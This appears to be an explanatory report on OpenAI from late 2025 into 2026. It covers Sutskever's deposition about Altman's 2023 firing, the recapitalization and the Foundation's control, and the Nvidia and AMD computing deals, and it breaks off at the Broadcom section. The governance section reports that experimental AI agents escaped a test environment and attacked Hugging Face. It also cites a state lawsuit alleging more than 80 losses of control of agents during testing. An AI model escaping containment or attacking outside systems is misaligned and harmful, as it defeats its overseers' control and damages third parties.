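# OpenAI from October to December 2025: recapitalization, computing deals and the bubble debate

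## How was OpenAI governed, and what did Sutskever testify about its 2023 crisis?

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Between late September and December 2025 it changed its legal form, announced computing deals worth more than a trillion dollars, and released the Sora 2 video app and the GPT-5.1 language model. Sworn testimony by Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, also became public during this period. He testified about November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days.

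OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders, who included Altman, Sutskever, Greg Brockman and Elon Musk, wanted to benefit the public by developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can. They came to think they needed a for-profit arm to attract talent and capital. According to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), Musk, who donated $38 million, wanted control of that arm, and the other founders refused. Musk left the board in 2018.

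OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Investors could earn only a fixed multiple of their investment, 100 times for the earliest investors, and anything above that cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board also governed the subsidiary, so directors who did not answer to shareholders could dismiss the chief executive.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit would no longer control. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. PBC status does not determine who appoints those directors, which was the disputed part of the plan. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped its proposal to end the nonprofit's control but still planned to make the subsidiary a PBC. The nonprofit has formally remained in control since the recapitalization of 28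 October 2025.

### The firing and the lawsuit

The nonprofit board had used its power over the chief executive once. On Friday 17 November 2023, it announced that it had fired Altman for a lack of candor and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, as Fortune (2023) reported the next day. The board then had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Sutskever and the three independent directors formed the majority, and they also removed Brockman from the board.

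By Monday Sutskever had changed sides, and was reported to "deeply regret" his role and to be threatening to quit unless the board resigned (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). Employees protested, investors led by Microsoft pressed for Altman's return, and he was back after five days with a largely new board. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he had tried to make sure Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft if they did not go back, according to the running trial notes of Field and Lopatto (2026). So the directors had the legal right to remove Altman, but they could not make the removal last because the staff could leave and had somewhere else to work.

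Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a California state court in February 2024 and again in federal court that August. He alleged that they had enriched themselves by turning a charity he had funded into a business. Altman's honesty became part of the case, and on 1 October 2025 lawyers for the parties questioned Sutskever under oath in a pretrial deposition. The transcript came out around the start of November, and *Ilya’s 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details* (Sun, 2025) discussed it on 2 November.

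The court released only a few runs of pages from the transcript, which is more than 350 pages long. One run breaks off just as Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asks why the board agreed to resign and reinstate Altman. In January 2026 the court unsealed thousands more pages of evidence, including depositions of Altman, Murati, Toner and McCauley. Heath (2026) noted in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that these depositions were also partial.

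### The memo

Most of the released testimony concerns a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote about Altman in 2023. He said the independent directors asked for it after he had told them what he thought of Altman. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo, who wanted to know whether Sutskever had screenshots, though it might have come from all three directors together.

The memo's first page accuses Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. When Molo asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered "Termination".

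Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, not to Altman, and used a form of disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. He said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He also wrote a similar memo criticizing Brockman and sent it to the board. At the time of the deposition, Sutskever's lawyers had a copy of the Brockman memo and Musk's did not, and at the end of the day the two sides argued over whether anyone had asked for it.

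By the time he wrote the memo, Sutskever had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. He would not call this planning, because for most of that time it was not feasible. He was waiting for a board on which the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors then left in quick succession, for reasons he no longer remembered, which changed the balance of the board. Sutskever described a long-standing judgment about how Altman managed people, which is hard to reconcile with the theory, popular in late 2023, that sudden alarm over a laboratory discovery prompted the removal.

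### What Sutskever saw and what Murati told him

Molo questioned Sutskever about the accusations. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, then asked him how he knew what he had written in each section of the memo. He repeatedly named Murati as his source. Most or all of the screenshots came from her, including one of text messages between Brockman and Altman.

| Allegation in the memo | Sutskever's source | What he did to check it |
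|---|---|---|
| Altman told Sutskever and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | Partly his own dealings with Altman | He was one of the two people involved |
| Altman lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, thought of a safety board's role in reviewing GPT-4 Turbo | Murati | Did not speak to Kwon |
| Altman subtly retaliated against Murati for her feedback | Murati's screenshots | Did not speak to Diane Yoon, who had sat in on meetings between them |
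| Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman once ran, pushed him out for similar behavior | Murati, relaying the executive Brad Lightcap | Did not ask Lightcap |
| The payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | Did not ask Brockman |

Sutskever said he had not gone to the people named because it had not occurred to him and he had fully believed Murati. He acknowledged that he had thought he knew what happened in the GPT-4 Turbo episode but, in hindsight, had not. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". When Eddy asked whether he had since come across facts that changed his view, he said no.

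The memo is weaker evidence because one executive with her own grievances against Altman chose most of what the directors saw. Still, a screenshot of a text message is a record of that message, whoever passes it on. Sutskever did suggest in the memo that the directors talk to others, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He didn't know whether anyone had, and he recalled no discussion among the directors about doing so.

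He said the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced in board matters. Toner's testimony, played at the trial in 2026, supports his account of the haste. Field and Lopatto reported that she said the directors did not consult Microsoft or any other investor, pull Altman's or Brockman's personnel files, or give either man a chance to give his side.

But the directors also had grounds that did not depend on Murati's screenshots. The main one, according to Field and Lopatto's notes, was that Altman had not been entirely candid with the board about his interests in an OpenAI startup fund. Altman had also told Sutskever that another director thought Toner should resign over a paper she had written, but that director denied saying so. WilmerHale, the law firm that a committee of the new board hired to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion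 and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

Sutskever's interests are hard to weigh. He held about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares when the board fired Altman, according to Heath, and he told the lawyers that he had not been worried about losing them. At the deposition he still had a stake in OpenAI and guessed that it was paying his legal fees. He was also running a competitor, Safe Superintelligence, which he founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024. His shares gave him a reason to go easy on Altman, and he did not, which counts somewhat in favor of his account.

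### The talks with Anthropic

Sutskever also testified that on the weekend after the firing, the board discussed a proposal for Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The Information pointed out that this could have put Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in charge of OpenAI.

Sutskever did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had contacted the other first. He had first-hand knowledge of two calls. On one, Toner told the other directors about the proposal. On the other, with Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and at least one more person from Anthropic, he heard Anthropic's representatives express excitement and raise practical obstacles, though he could not say what the obstacles were. The talks ended "extremely briefly" after they began. He said he had been very unhappy about the idea, while the other directors were "a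 lot more supportive", Toner most of all.

Toner disputed this on X soon after the transcript appeared. Her post, reproduced in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*, called part of his account false, saying she had not arranged the call with Anthropic, and disagreed that the directors other than Sutskever had supported a merger. Her trial testimony was milder than either version. Field and Lopatto quote her as calling a merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". She and Sutskever agree that the board considered the idea but disagree about how much the directors favored it. Anthropic does not appear to have given a public account.

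OpenAI's lawyer, Eddy, asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker linked to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. Eddy also asked about an October 2023 article by Toner. Sutskever remembered the article as praising Anthropic and thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He had at one point supported asking her to leave the board. The questions seem meant to suggest that Toner favored a competitor, but nothing in the released pages shows that this affected her vote.

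Sutskever also described a meeting at which executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but his answer that week was "definitely" no. He had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way about Altman's dismissal, and had badly misjudged them.

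### The 2026 trial

The case went to trial in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026. Sutskever testified on 11 May and stood by the substance of his deposition. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he confirmed the memo and the meeting with Anthropic, and said he had considered removing Altman for a year or more. He added that he had discussed the removal with Murati "for a long time", which suggests she was more than a passive source of screenshots. He put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion. He said he then signed the letter calling for Altman's return because he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed, Fortune (2026) reported.

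Murati's testimony mattered more for the memo's credibility because so much of the memo relied on her. She told the court that she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). This put the memo's central charge on the record from someone who claimed to have seen the behavior, but it did not corroborate each episode. According to the headline of Field's article about Murati's deposition, her "receipts" mostly confused her story. Toner described a pattern of behavior and said no single incident was the cause. McCauley said that people in the company had begun to copy Altman's lying.

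Altman testified on 12 May. Molo opened by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy, and Altman replied "I believe so", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He told the jury that there had been misunderstandings and criticized how the board had handled his removal. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

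The jury did not have to choose between these accounts. Musk wanted $150 billion in damages paid to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed from their jobs, and the for-profit conversion undone. OpenAI argued that his donations had come with no conditions and that he had sued too late. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors agreed unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year filing deadline. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and a related claim against Microsoft (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict form covered only the deadline, according to The Decoder (2026).

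No court has decided whether OpenAI's founders betrayed a charity, or whether Altman lied to his board. The new structure survived and Altman kept his job, although The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) judged that the witnesses who called him dishonest had hurt his reputation. Musk dismissed the outcome as a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers had already suggested that he would struggle there, because whether he sued in time is a question of fact and she saw substantial evidence for the jury's answer. As of early December 2026, it was unclear whether Musk had gone through with the appeal.

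## Who has controlled OpenAI since the recapitalization of 28 October 2025?

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit formerly named OpenAI, Inc., has legal control of OpenAI. It owns only about a quarter of OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company that runs the business, but a special class of shares lets it choose all of the company's directors. By October 2026, however, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the company's board, so most of the people who were supposed to hold the company to its mission were also directors of the company.

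### Who owns OpenAI

The recapitalization replaced the old profit-capped interests with ordinary shares, which have no cap. The Foundation received about 26% and Microsoft about 27%, according to a Japanese-language summary of TechCrunch's report on the deal. Employees and other investors hold the remaining 47% or so. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor (2025), valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company.

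In return, the Foundation gave up its claim on profits above the old caps, which would have been worth a great deal if OpenAI had become as profitable as its founders hoped. It now has a fixed share and a warrant, which is a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, according to OpenAI's description of its structure. At the end of 2025, the Foundation's equity was worth about $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

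Taylor said the Foundation would begin by committing $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", meaning technical work to limit AI's risks. He didn't say when it would spend the money. According to EconoTimes, the Foundation gave about $41 million in grants in 2025, which is less than 0.2% of the pledge. This is weak evidence of how the Foundation will treat the pledge, because the recapitalization came only two months before the end of the year. The Foundation now lists three initial programs, including life sciences and AI resilience.

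Taylor presented the Foundation's stake as a way to turn OpenAI's commercial success into philanthropy. But the stake also means that the Foundation loses money if it slows the company down.

### How a minority owner appoints the board

The Foundation's control comes from its Class N shares, which are separate from its 26% stake. The main public account of these shares is the memorandum of understanding (MOU) that the California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed with OpenAI on 27 October. While the Foundation holds the Class N shares, its board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors. Microsoft, the employees and the other investors together hold about 74% of the ordinary shares but could not appoint a director even if they all voted together.

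The Foundation can also remove directors. In the MOU, the word "sole" covers only appointments, so the MOU does not rule out removal by others. The Foundation would still choose the replacement.

The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or its main assets, issue more Class N shares, or weaken the rights attached to them. It needs the same approval to create most other kinds of shares that can vote for directors, which prevents the company from diluting the Foundation's control by issuing new stock.

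The Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still choose the board, because its control does not depend on the stake. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) warned investors of this in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. Both belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups. They wrote after OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing, which AP (2026) had reported in June. They want the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, to make OpenAI disclose such risks before it sells shares to the public.

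The Foundation could also give up control while keeping its stake. Under the MOU, its board decides whether to relinquish the Class N shares that give the Foundation control.

### What the attorneys general obtained

Two state attorneys general could have objected to the recapitalization. Rob Bonta of California supervises charitable assets held in his state. Kathy Jennings of Delaware represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Both agreed not to object after OpenAI accepted conditions.

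Under the MOU, the Foundation and the company share the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors must consider only that mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders", an exception to the usual PBC balancing. They can weigh shareholders' interests when they decide on prices, acquisitions or advertising.

Much therefore depends on what counts as a safety issue. Aguilar and Bracy point out that the company's articles of incorporation do not define "safety and security decisions". Training a larger model quickly, for example, is a commercial decision that also affects safety.

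The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board, oversees OpenAI's safety practices in developing and releasing models. It can require safety measures or halt a release. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but may attend all of its board and committee meetings.

The Foundation must also give Bonta's office at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice period starts only once OpenAI has supplied all the material facts, and the Foundation pays for any experts the office hires to review them. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court before these changes happen, but the MOU does not let him veto them.

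Delaware obtained mostly the same terms, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings secured advance notice of significant governance changes, but her announcement did not specify how far in advance. It called for at least two directors, including the SSC's chair, to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year. California's version required the chair and at least one "current" Foundation director to do so.

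### If the committee objects to a release

Suppose OpenAI's tests show that a new model is below the risk thresholds in the company's safety policy. Management wants to release it, but the SSC thinks the tests missed something.

The SSC can stop the release under clause 11 of the MOU, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Under clause 9, a contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety-related actions. If management went ahead anyway, the company would breach that contract, and the Foundation's board could remove the company's directors under clause 2.

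The company's own board could also stop the release. Under clause 8, directors who favored release could not argue that a delay would cost the company revenue. But because the mission is to benefit humanity, they could nearly always argue that releasing the model would serve it.

Bonta could not block the model under the MOU. If OpenAI ignored the committee, he could take the dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court under clause 24.

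The easiest way around an SSC objection would be for the Foundation's board to replace the members who objected, which would not obviously breach anything. The MOU names the committee's chair and bars that person from the company's board, but it has no rule about the other members or their number. Taking away the committee's power to halt releases would contradict clause 11, under which the committee "will continue to have" that power. OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about material changes to the committee's authority, but it does not need his consent.

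### Microsoft and the AGI panel

Microsoft owns slightly more of OpenAI than the Foundation does but has no right to appoint directors, so its influence comes mainly from contracts. Under the earlier agreement, OpenAI's nonprofit board could declare that the company had achieved AGI, and Microsoft would then lose access to technology developed afterward. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, therefore had reason to worry about how the board defined AGI.

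Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms on 28 October 2025. The deal also committed OpenAI to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services. An independent panel of experts now had to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods used to develop models, would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.

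So OpenAI's board could no longer decide the matter alone, and much less depended on the decision. It came to matter even less in April 2026, when OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that the revenue payments would run until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress, subject to a cap. Microsoft's license to the models and products still runs to 2032, but it is no longer exclusive.

### Can the same people sit on both boards?

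Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the Foundation's control "illusory". Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, said the result was contrary to OpenAI's mission but much better than the first plan. These judgments are compatible because the attorneys general stopped the December 2024 plan to end nonprofit control but did not ensure that the people exercising control would be independent of the company.

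Taylor claimed that the new structure had "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions he secured ensured OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritize safety. The MOU provides some protection against conflicts of interest by requiring most of the company's directors to be independent of management and anyone who serves on both boards to take annual training on the duties owed to each. But the company's board decides which of its members count as independent, and training does little to resolve the conflict created by serving on both boards.

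*OpenAI Report Card*, a review that critics of the deal published on its first anniversary, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It also listed directors' outside interests. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the MOU. These holdings give some directors personal financial reasons, besides their duties to shareholders, to want OpenAI to keep spending, though they do not prove that anyone acted improperly.

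A broader criticism is that legal structure makes little difference. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compared Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose structures are quite different, and argued that all three settle conflicts between mission and money in favor of money, because AI costs so much that they must keep attracting investors. The best counterevidence from OpenAI would be a case in which the Foundation made the company accept a serious commercial loss for safety. The closest candidates are two pauses in training in 2026, but it is unclear whether the Foundation played any part in them.

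### How the terms worked in 2026

OpenAI met the deadline for Foundation-only directors seven weeks early. On 9 September 2026, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped develop a standard method for training language models from human feedback while at OpenAI. Like Kolter, he serves only on the Foundation's board. In July, OpenAI had added two bankers, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). They joined both boards, so neither counted toward the requirement.

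This clearly satisfies Delaware's requirement for two such directors. California's wording is harder to apply, because a "current" director could mean someone who was already on the Foundation's board in October 2025 and would have to leave the company's board. On that reading, appointing a newcomer would not be enough. The *OpenAI Report Card* still accepts that Christiano's appointment met the condition.

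Christiano also joined the SSC. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, stressing that these were subjective estimates. He said his joining neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's safety practices. His appointment gives the committee a member willing to speak publicly about the risk of losing control of AI, but he and Kolter have only two of the eleven votes on the full board.

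The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report (2026). If so, it must have allowed the release of Astra at the start of September. But the most serious failures of 2026 involved models that OpenAI had not released. In July, agents running on experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. A power to halt releases could not have prevented this. The SSC's duty to oversee safety in "model development" probably covers such tests, but the MOU is much less specific about what the committee can do at that stage. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents as of InternetUA's report on 11 September.

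In August OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety work, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). It paused again from 20 September to 1 October. It is not publicly clear whether the SSC ordered these pauses, approved them or only heard about them. The difference matters because management can end a pause it chose itself whenever it likes, while an order from the SSC would show the Foundation using its power.

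The *OpenAI Report Card* faults the Foundation for possibly failing to staff the SSC properly, and describes proper staffing as a requirement of the MOU. The MOU has no such clause. Under clause 13, the company must lend the Foundation employees, technology and other resources free of charge when the Foundation reasonably needs them, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could therefore demand a substantial staff for the committee.

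### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued the Foundation and the company in the San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's Office announced the suit in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which accused OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* filed by the California Attorney General's Office, the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents had escaped, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. To show how serious the danger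 is, the complaint quotes a warning about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" that is identical to a sentence in Christiano's statement on joining the board of the Foundation, which is a defendant in the case.

Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not for breach of the MOU, which the complaint's introduction does not mention. Clause 23 of the MOU left him free to bring other cases, and the statutes suit his purpose better because he is seeking a court order and civil penalties, which the MOU does not set. His allegation that OpenAI has been secretive does overlap with the MOU, however. He says the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. Under clause 18, OpenAI had already agreed to meet regularly with his office and give it timely information about its operations.

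OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). Attorney General Bonta's allegations are untested. If the court grants the order he wants, a judge will be able to impose safety requirements on OpenAI's testing whether or not the Foundation's directors choose to.

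## How did the computing deals work, and which were binding?

OpenAI's firmest commitments were its contracts to rent computing capacity from cloud companies, above all Oracle and Microsoft. The best-known deal, Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion, was a letter of intent that did not bind either company to complete the investment. AMD's deal was partly binding because OpenAI promised to buy one gigawatt of chips but could choose whether to buy five more. Broadcom and OpenAI have not published enough about their deal to show how much OpenAI must buy.

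### What OpenAI ordered

Compute means the chips, data centers and power used to train and run AI models. Companies state the size of large projects in gigawatts (GW), a unit of electrical power. One gigawatt is about the output of a typical nuclear reactor, and ten could supply 8 to 9 million US households, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Nvidia announce 10-gigawatt partnership for AI infrastructure*. The largest single AI sites announced by then were 1 to 2 GW. A gigawatt does not measure computing work directly, because newer chips do more with the same power.

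OpenAI's executives put the cost of one gigawatt at about $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts*. The table below uses that figure to calculate the building costs for Nvidia and AMD. Broadcom and OpenAI disclosed no financial terms (ETCentric's *OpenAI & Broadcom Developing Custom AI Accelerator Chips*, 2025), so the table uses an outside estimate from The AI Track's *OpenAI and Broadcom Partner on $350–500B, 10 GW AI Accelerator*. The Amazon and CoreWeave values come from a tally by the investor Tomasz Tunguz, and the Oracle value comes from press reports of September 2025.

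| Supplier | Announced | Capacity | Value | Who pays whom | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 22 September 2025 | 10 GW | Investment of up to $100 billion (stated); about $500 billion to build (estimate) | Nvidia buys OpenAI shares; OpenAI buys Nvidia systems | Not completed as planned; reported replacement is a $30 billion share purchase |
| AMD | 6 October 2025 | 6 GW | About $300 billion to build (estimate) | OpenAI or its cloud providers buy chips; AMD gives OpenAI rights to shares | First systems running; total delivered not public |
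| Broadcom | 13 October 2025 | 10 GW | $350–500 billion (estimate) | OpenAI buys chips and networking equipment | First chip unveiled; deployment due to start by the end of 2026 |
| Oracle | July 2025 | 4.5 GW | About $300 billion (press reports) | OpenAI pays to use Oracle's data centers | First campus nearly complete; Oracle says it has all the funding it needs |
| Microsoft | 28 October 2025 | Not stated | $250 billion (stated) | OpenAI buys cloud services | A main supplier in 2026; amount used so far unclear |
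| Amazon | 3 November 2025 | Not stated in GW | $38 billion over seven years (stated) | OpenAI buys cloud services | A main supplier in 2026; planned capacity due by the end of the year |
| CoreWeave | March to September 2025 | Not stated in GW | $22.4 billion (stated) | OpenAI buys cloud services | Amount used so far unclear |

### Nvidia's investment and circular financing

On 22 September, OpenAI and Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI and its partners would prepare a site with enough power, then install Nvidia's systems there. As each gigawatt of these systems came into use, Nvidia would buy more OpenAI shares. The companies aimed to bring the first gigawatt online in the second half of 2026.

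At about $50 billion per gigawatt, ten gigawatts would cost $500 billion, and Nvidia's $100 billion would cover a fifth of that. If Nvidia invested in equal parts, OpenAI would receive $10 billion for each gigawatt and need another $40 billion. The rest would have to come from customers, other investors, lenders, or cloud companies willing to build first and charge OpenAI rent later.

A large part of the $50 billion would go back to Nvidia as payment for its systems. This is circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer that then buys the supplier's products. Nvidia would record a sale and receive OpenAI shares, in effect accepting shares as part of the payment.

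Critics objected to this at once, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Nvidia Fuel $1 Trillion AI Market With Circular Deals* (2025) reported. They worried mainly that suppliers' money could make demand for chips look stronger than it was. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, said OpenAI was "in no position to make any of these commitments". He told AFP that even selling shares at OpenAI's $500 billion valuation would not cover them, so it would have to borrow, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI big chip orders dwarf its revenues* (2025).

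Luria's objection seems the more serious one, because Nvidia's investment could have paid for at most $100 billion of Nvidia's own sales, and OpenAI still had to find $400 billion. But circular financing would make a failure worse. If OpenAI ran out of money, Nvidia would lose a large customer and much of the value of its OpenAI shares at the same time.

In December 2025, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, partly answered the critics. She said the new agreement with OpenAI was not included in the about $500 billion of demand that Nvidia expected for its two latest generations of systems in 2025 and 2026, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed*. So Nvidia was not counting on sales that its own investment would pay for. But Kress also said that OpenAI was already getting Nvidia's chips through cloud companies such as Microsoft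 and Oracle, so Nvidia's outlook still depended to some extent on OpenAI paying its cloud bills.

Others defended the general approach. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that meeting an "avalanche of demand" would take creative financing. Angelo Zino, an analyst at CFRA, thought OpenAI's growth and its more than 800 million ChatGPT users justified sharing the cost with partners.

### What happened to the $100 billion

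In September 2025 the companies expected to settle the details within weeks. On 2 December, Kress told investors that the companies "still haven't completed a definitive agreement". Nvidia had also warned in a quarterly filing that it might not complete the investment on the expected terms, or at all.

At the end of January 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI had stalled because some people at Nvidia doubted it. It also reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had privately criticized a lack of discipline in OpenAI's business. Huang called the suggestion that he was unhappy with OpenAI "nonsense", but he said the $100 billion "was never a commitment" and that Nvidia would consider each funding round separately (Wu and Lichtenberg, 2026, *Pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was ‘never a commitment’*). Asked whether the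 first gigawatt was on schedule, he said it was up to OpenAI.

In February, news outlets reported that Nvidia would buy $30 billion of OpenAI shares in place of the original plan. This would cover 6% of the $500 billion, down from 20%.

Huang was right that Nvidia had not committed itself. The September announcement described a letter of intent and said only that Nvidia "intends to invest". But Huang had called the project the biggest in the history of AI infrastructure, and Nvidia's shares rose 4% on the news. Investors who read only the headlines could easily have mistaken the letter of intent for a finished deal.

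### AMD's shares

AMD, a smaller rival of Nvidia, offered OpenAI its own shares instead of cash. The terms are in AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. AMD issued OpenAI a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares, roughly 10% of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI would pay just $1.6 million for all of them, but it has to earn them in batches:

1. OpenAI, or another company buying on its behalf, must buy enough AMD chips. The first batch requires delivery of 1 GW of MI450-series chips, and the full 160 million shares require purchases of 6 GW.
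2. AMD's share price must reach a target for each batch, rising to $600 for the last one.
3. OpenAI must meet further technical and commercial conditions before it can exercise its right to the shares.
4. OpenAI must do all this by 5 October 2030. AMD will then cancel any part of the warrant that OpenAI has not earned.

AMD removed the full schedule and the further conditions from the public version of the filing, so outsiders cannot tell how many shares come with the first gigawatt.

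If AMD's shares reached $600, the full warrant would be worth $96 billion. Six gigawatts at $50 billion each would cost $300 billion, so OpenAI could cover almost a third of the cost by selling the shares. AMD's other shareholders would bear this expense, because each would own a smaller part of the company. The warrant's stated purpose is to encourage OpenAI to make "substantial purchases", and the two companies agreed to treat it as a sales discount for tax purposes.

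The discount would come too late to pay for the first chips, because OpenAI has to take delivery before it earns any shares. The discount also depends on AMD's share price, which the announcement helped raise by nearly 24% that day.

Only the first gigawatt was a binding purchase. OpenAI can stop there and give up the rest of the shares.

Luria called the arrangement "another unhealthy dynamic" and thought it showed AMD's desperation to compete with Nvidia. AMD's later deal with Meta gives this view some support. In February 2026, AMD gave Meta a nearly identical warrant, also for 160 million shares and 6 GW, according to Boardroom Alpha. Unlike OpenAI, Meta has large advertising profits and did not need help paying for chips, which suggests that AMD offered the shares mainly to win large customers from Nvidia.

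AMD began shipping the MI455X, a chip in the MI450 series, in volume in the third quarter of 2026. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, said in November that OpenAI was one of several customers already running their first racks of these chips (Kovar, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, 2026). AMD did not say how much capacity OpenAI had received. OpenAI probably did not yet have its full first gigawatt, because Su described production as still at an early stage (Chinese-language transcript in Eastmoney, *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会*, 2026).

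AMD and its customers plan to deploy roughly 3 GW in 2027. OpenAI and Meta would have to buy 12 GW between them to earn all the shares under their warrants, and AMD also has other customers to supply. Deployment would therefore have to speed up for OpenAI to earn its full warrant by 2030. The warrants have already caused large non-cash adjustments to AMD's reported profit.

### Broadcom's custom chips

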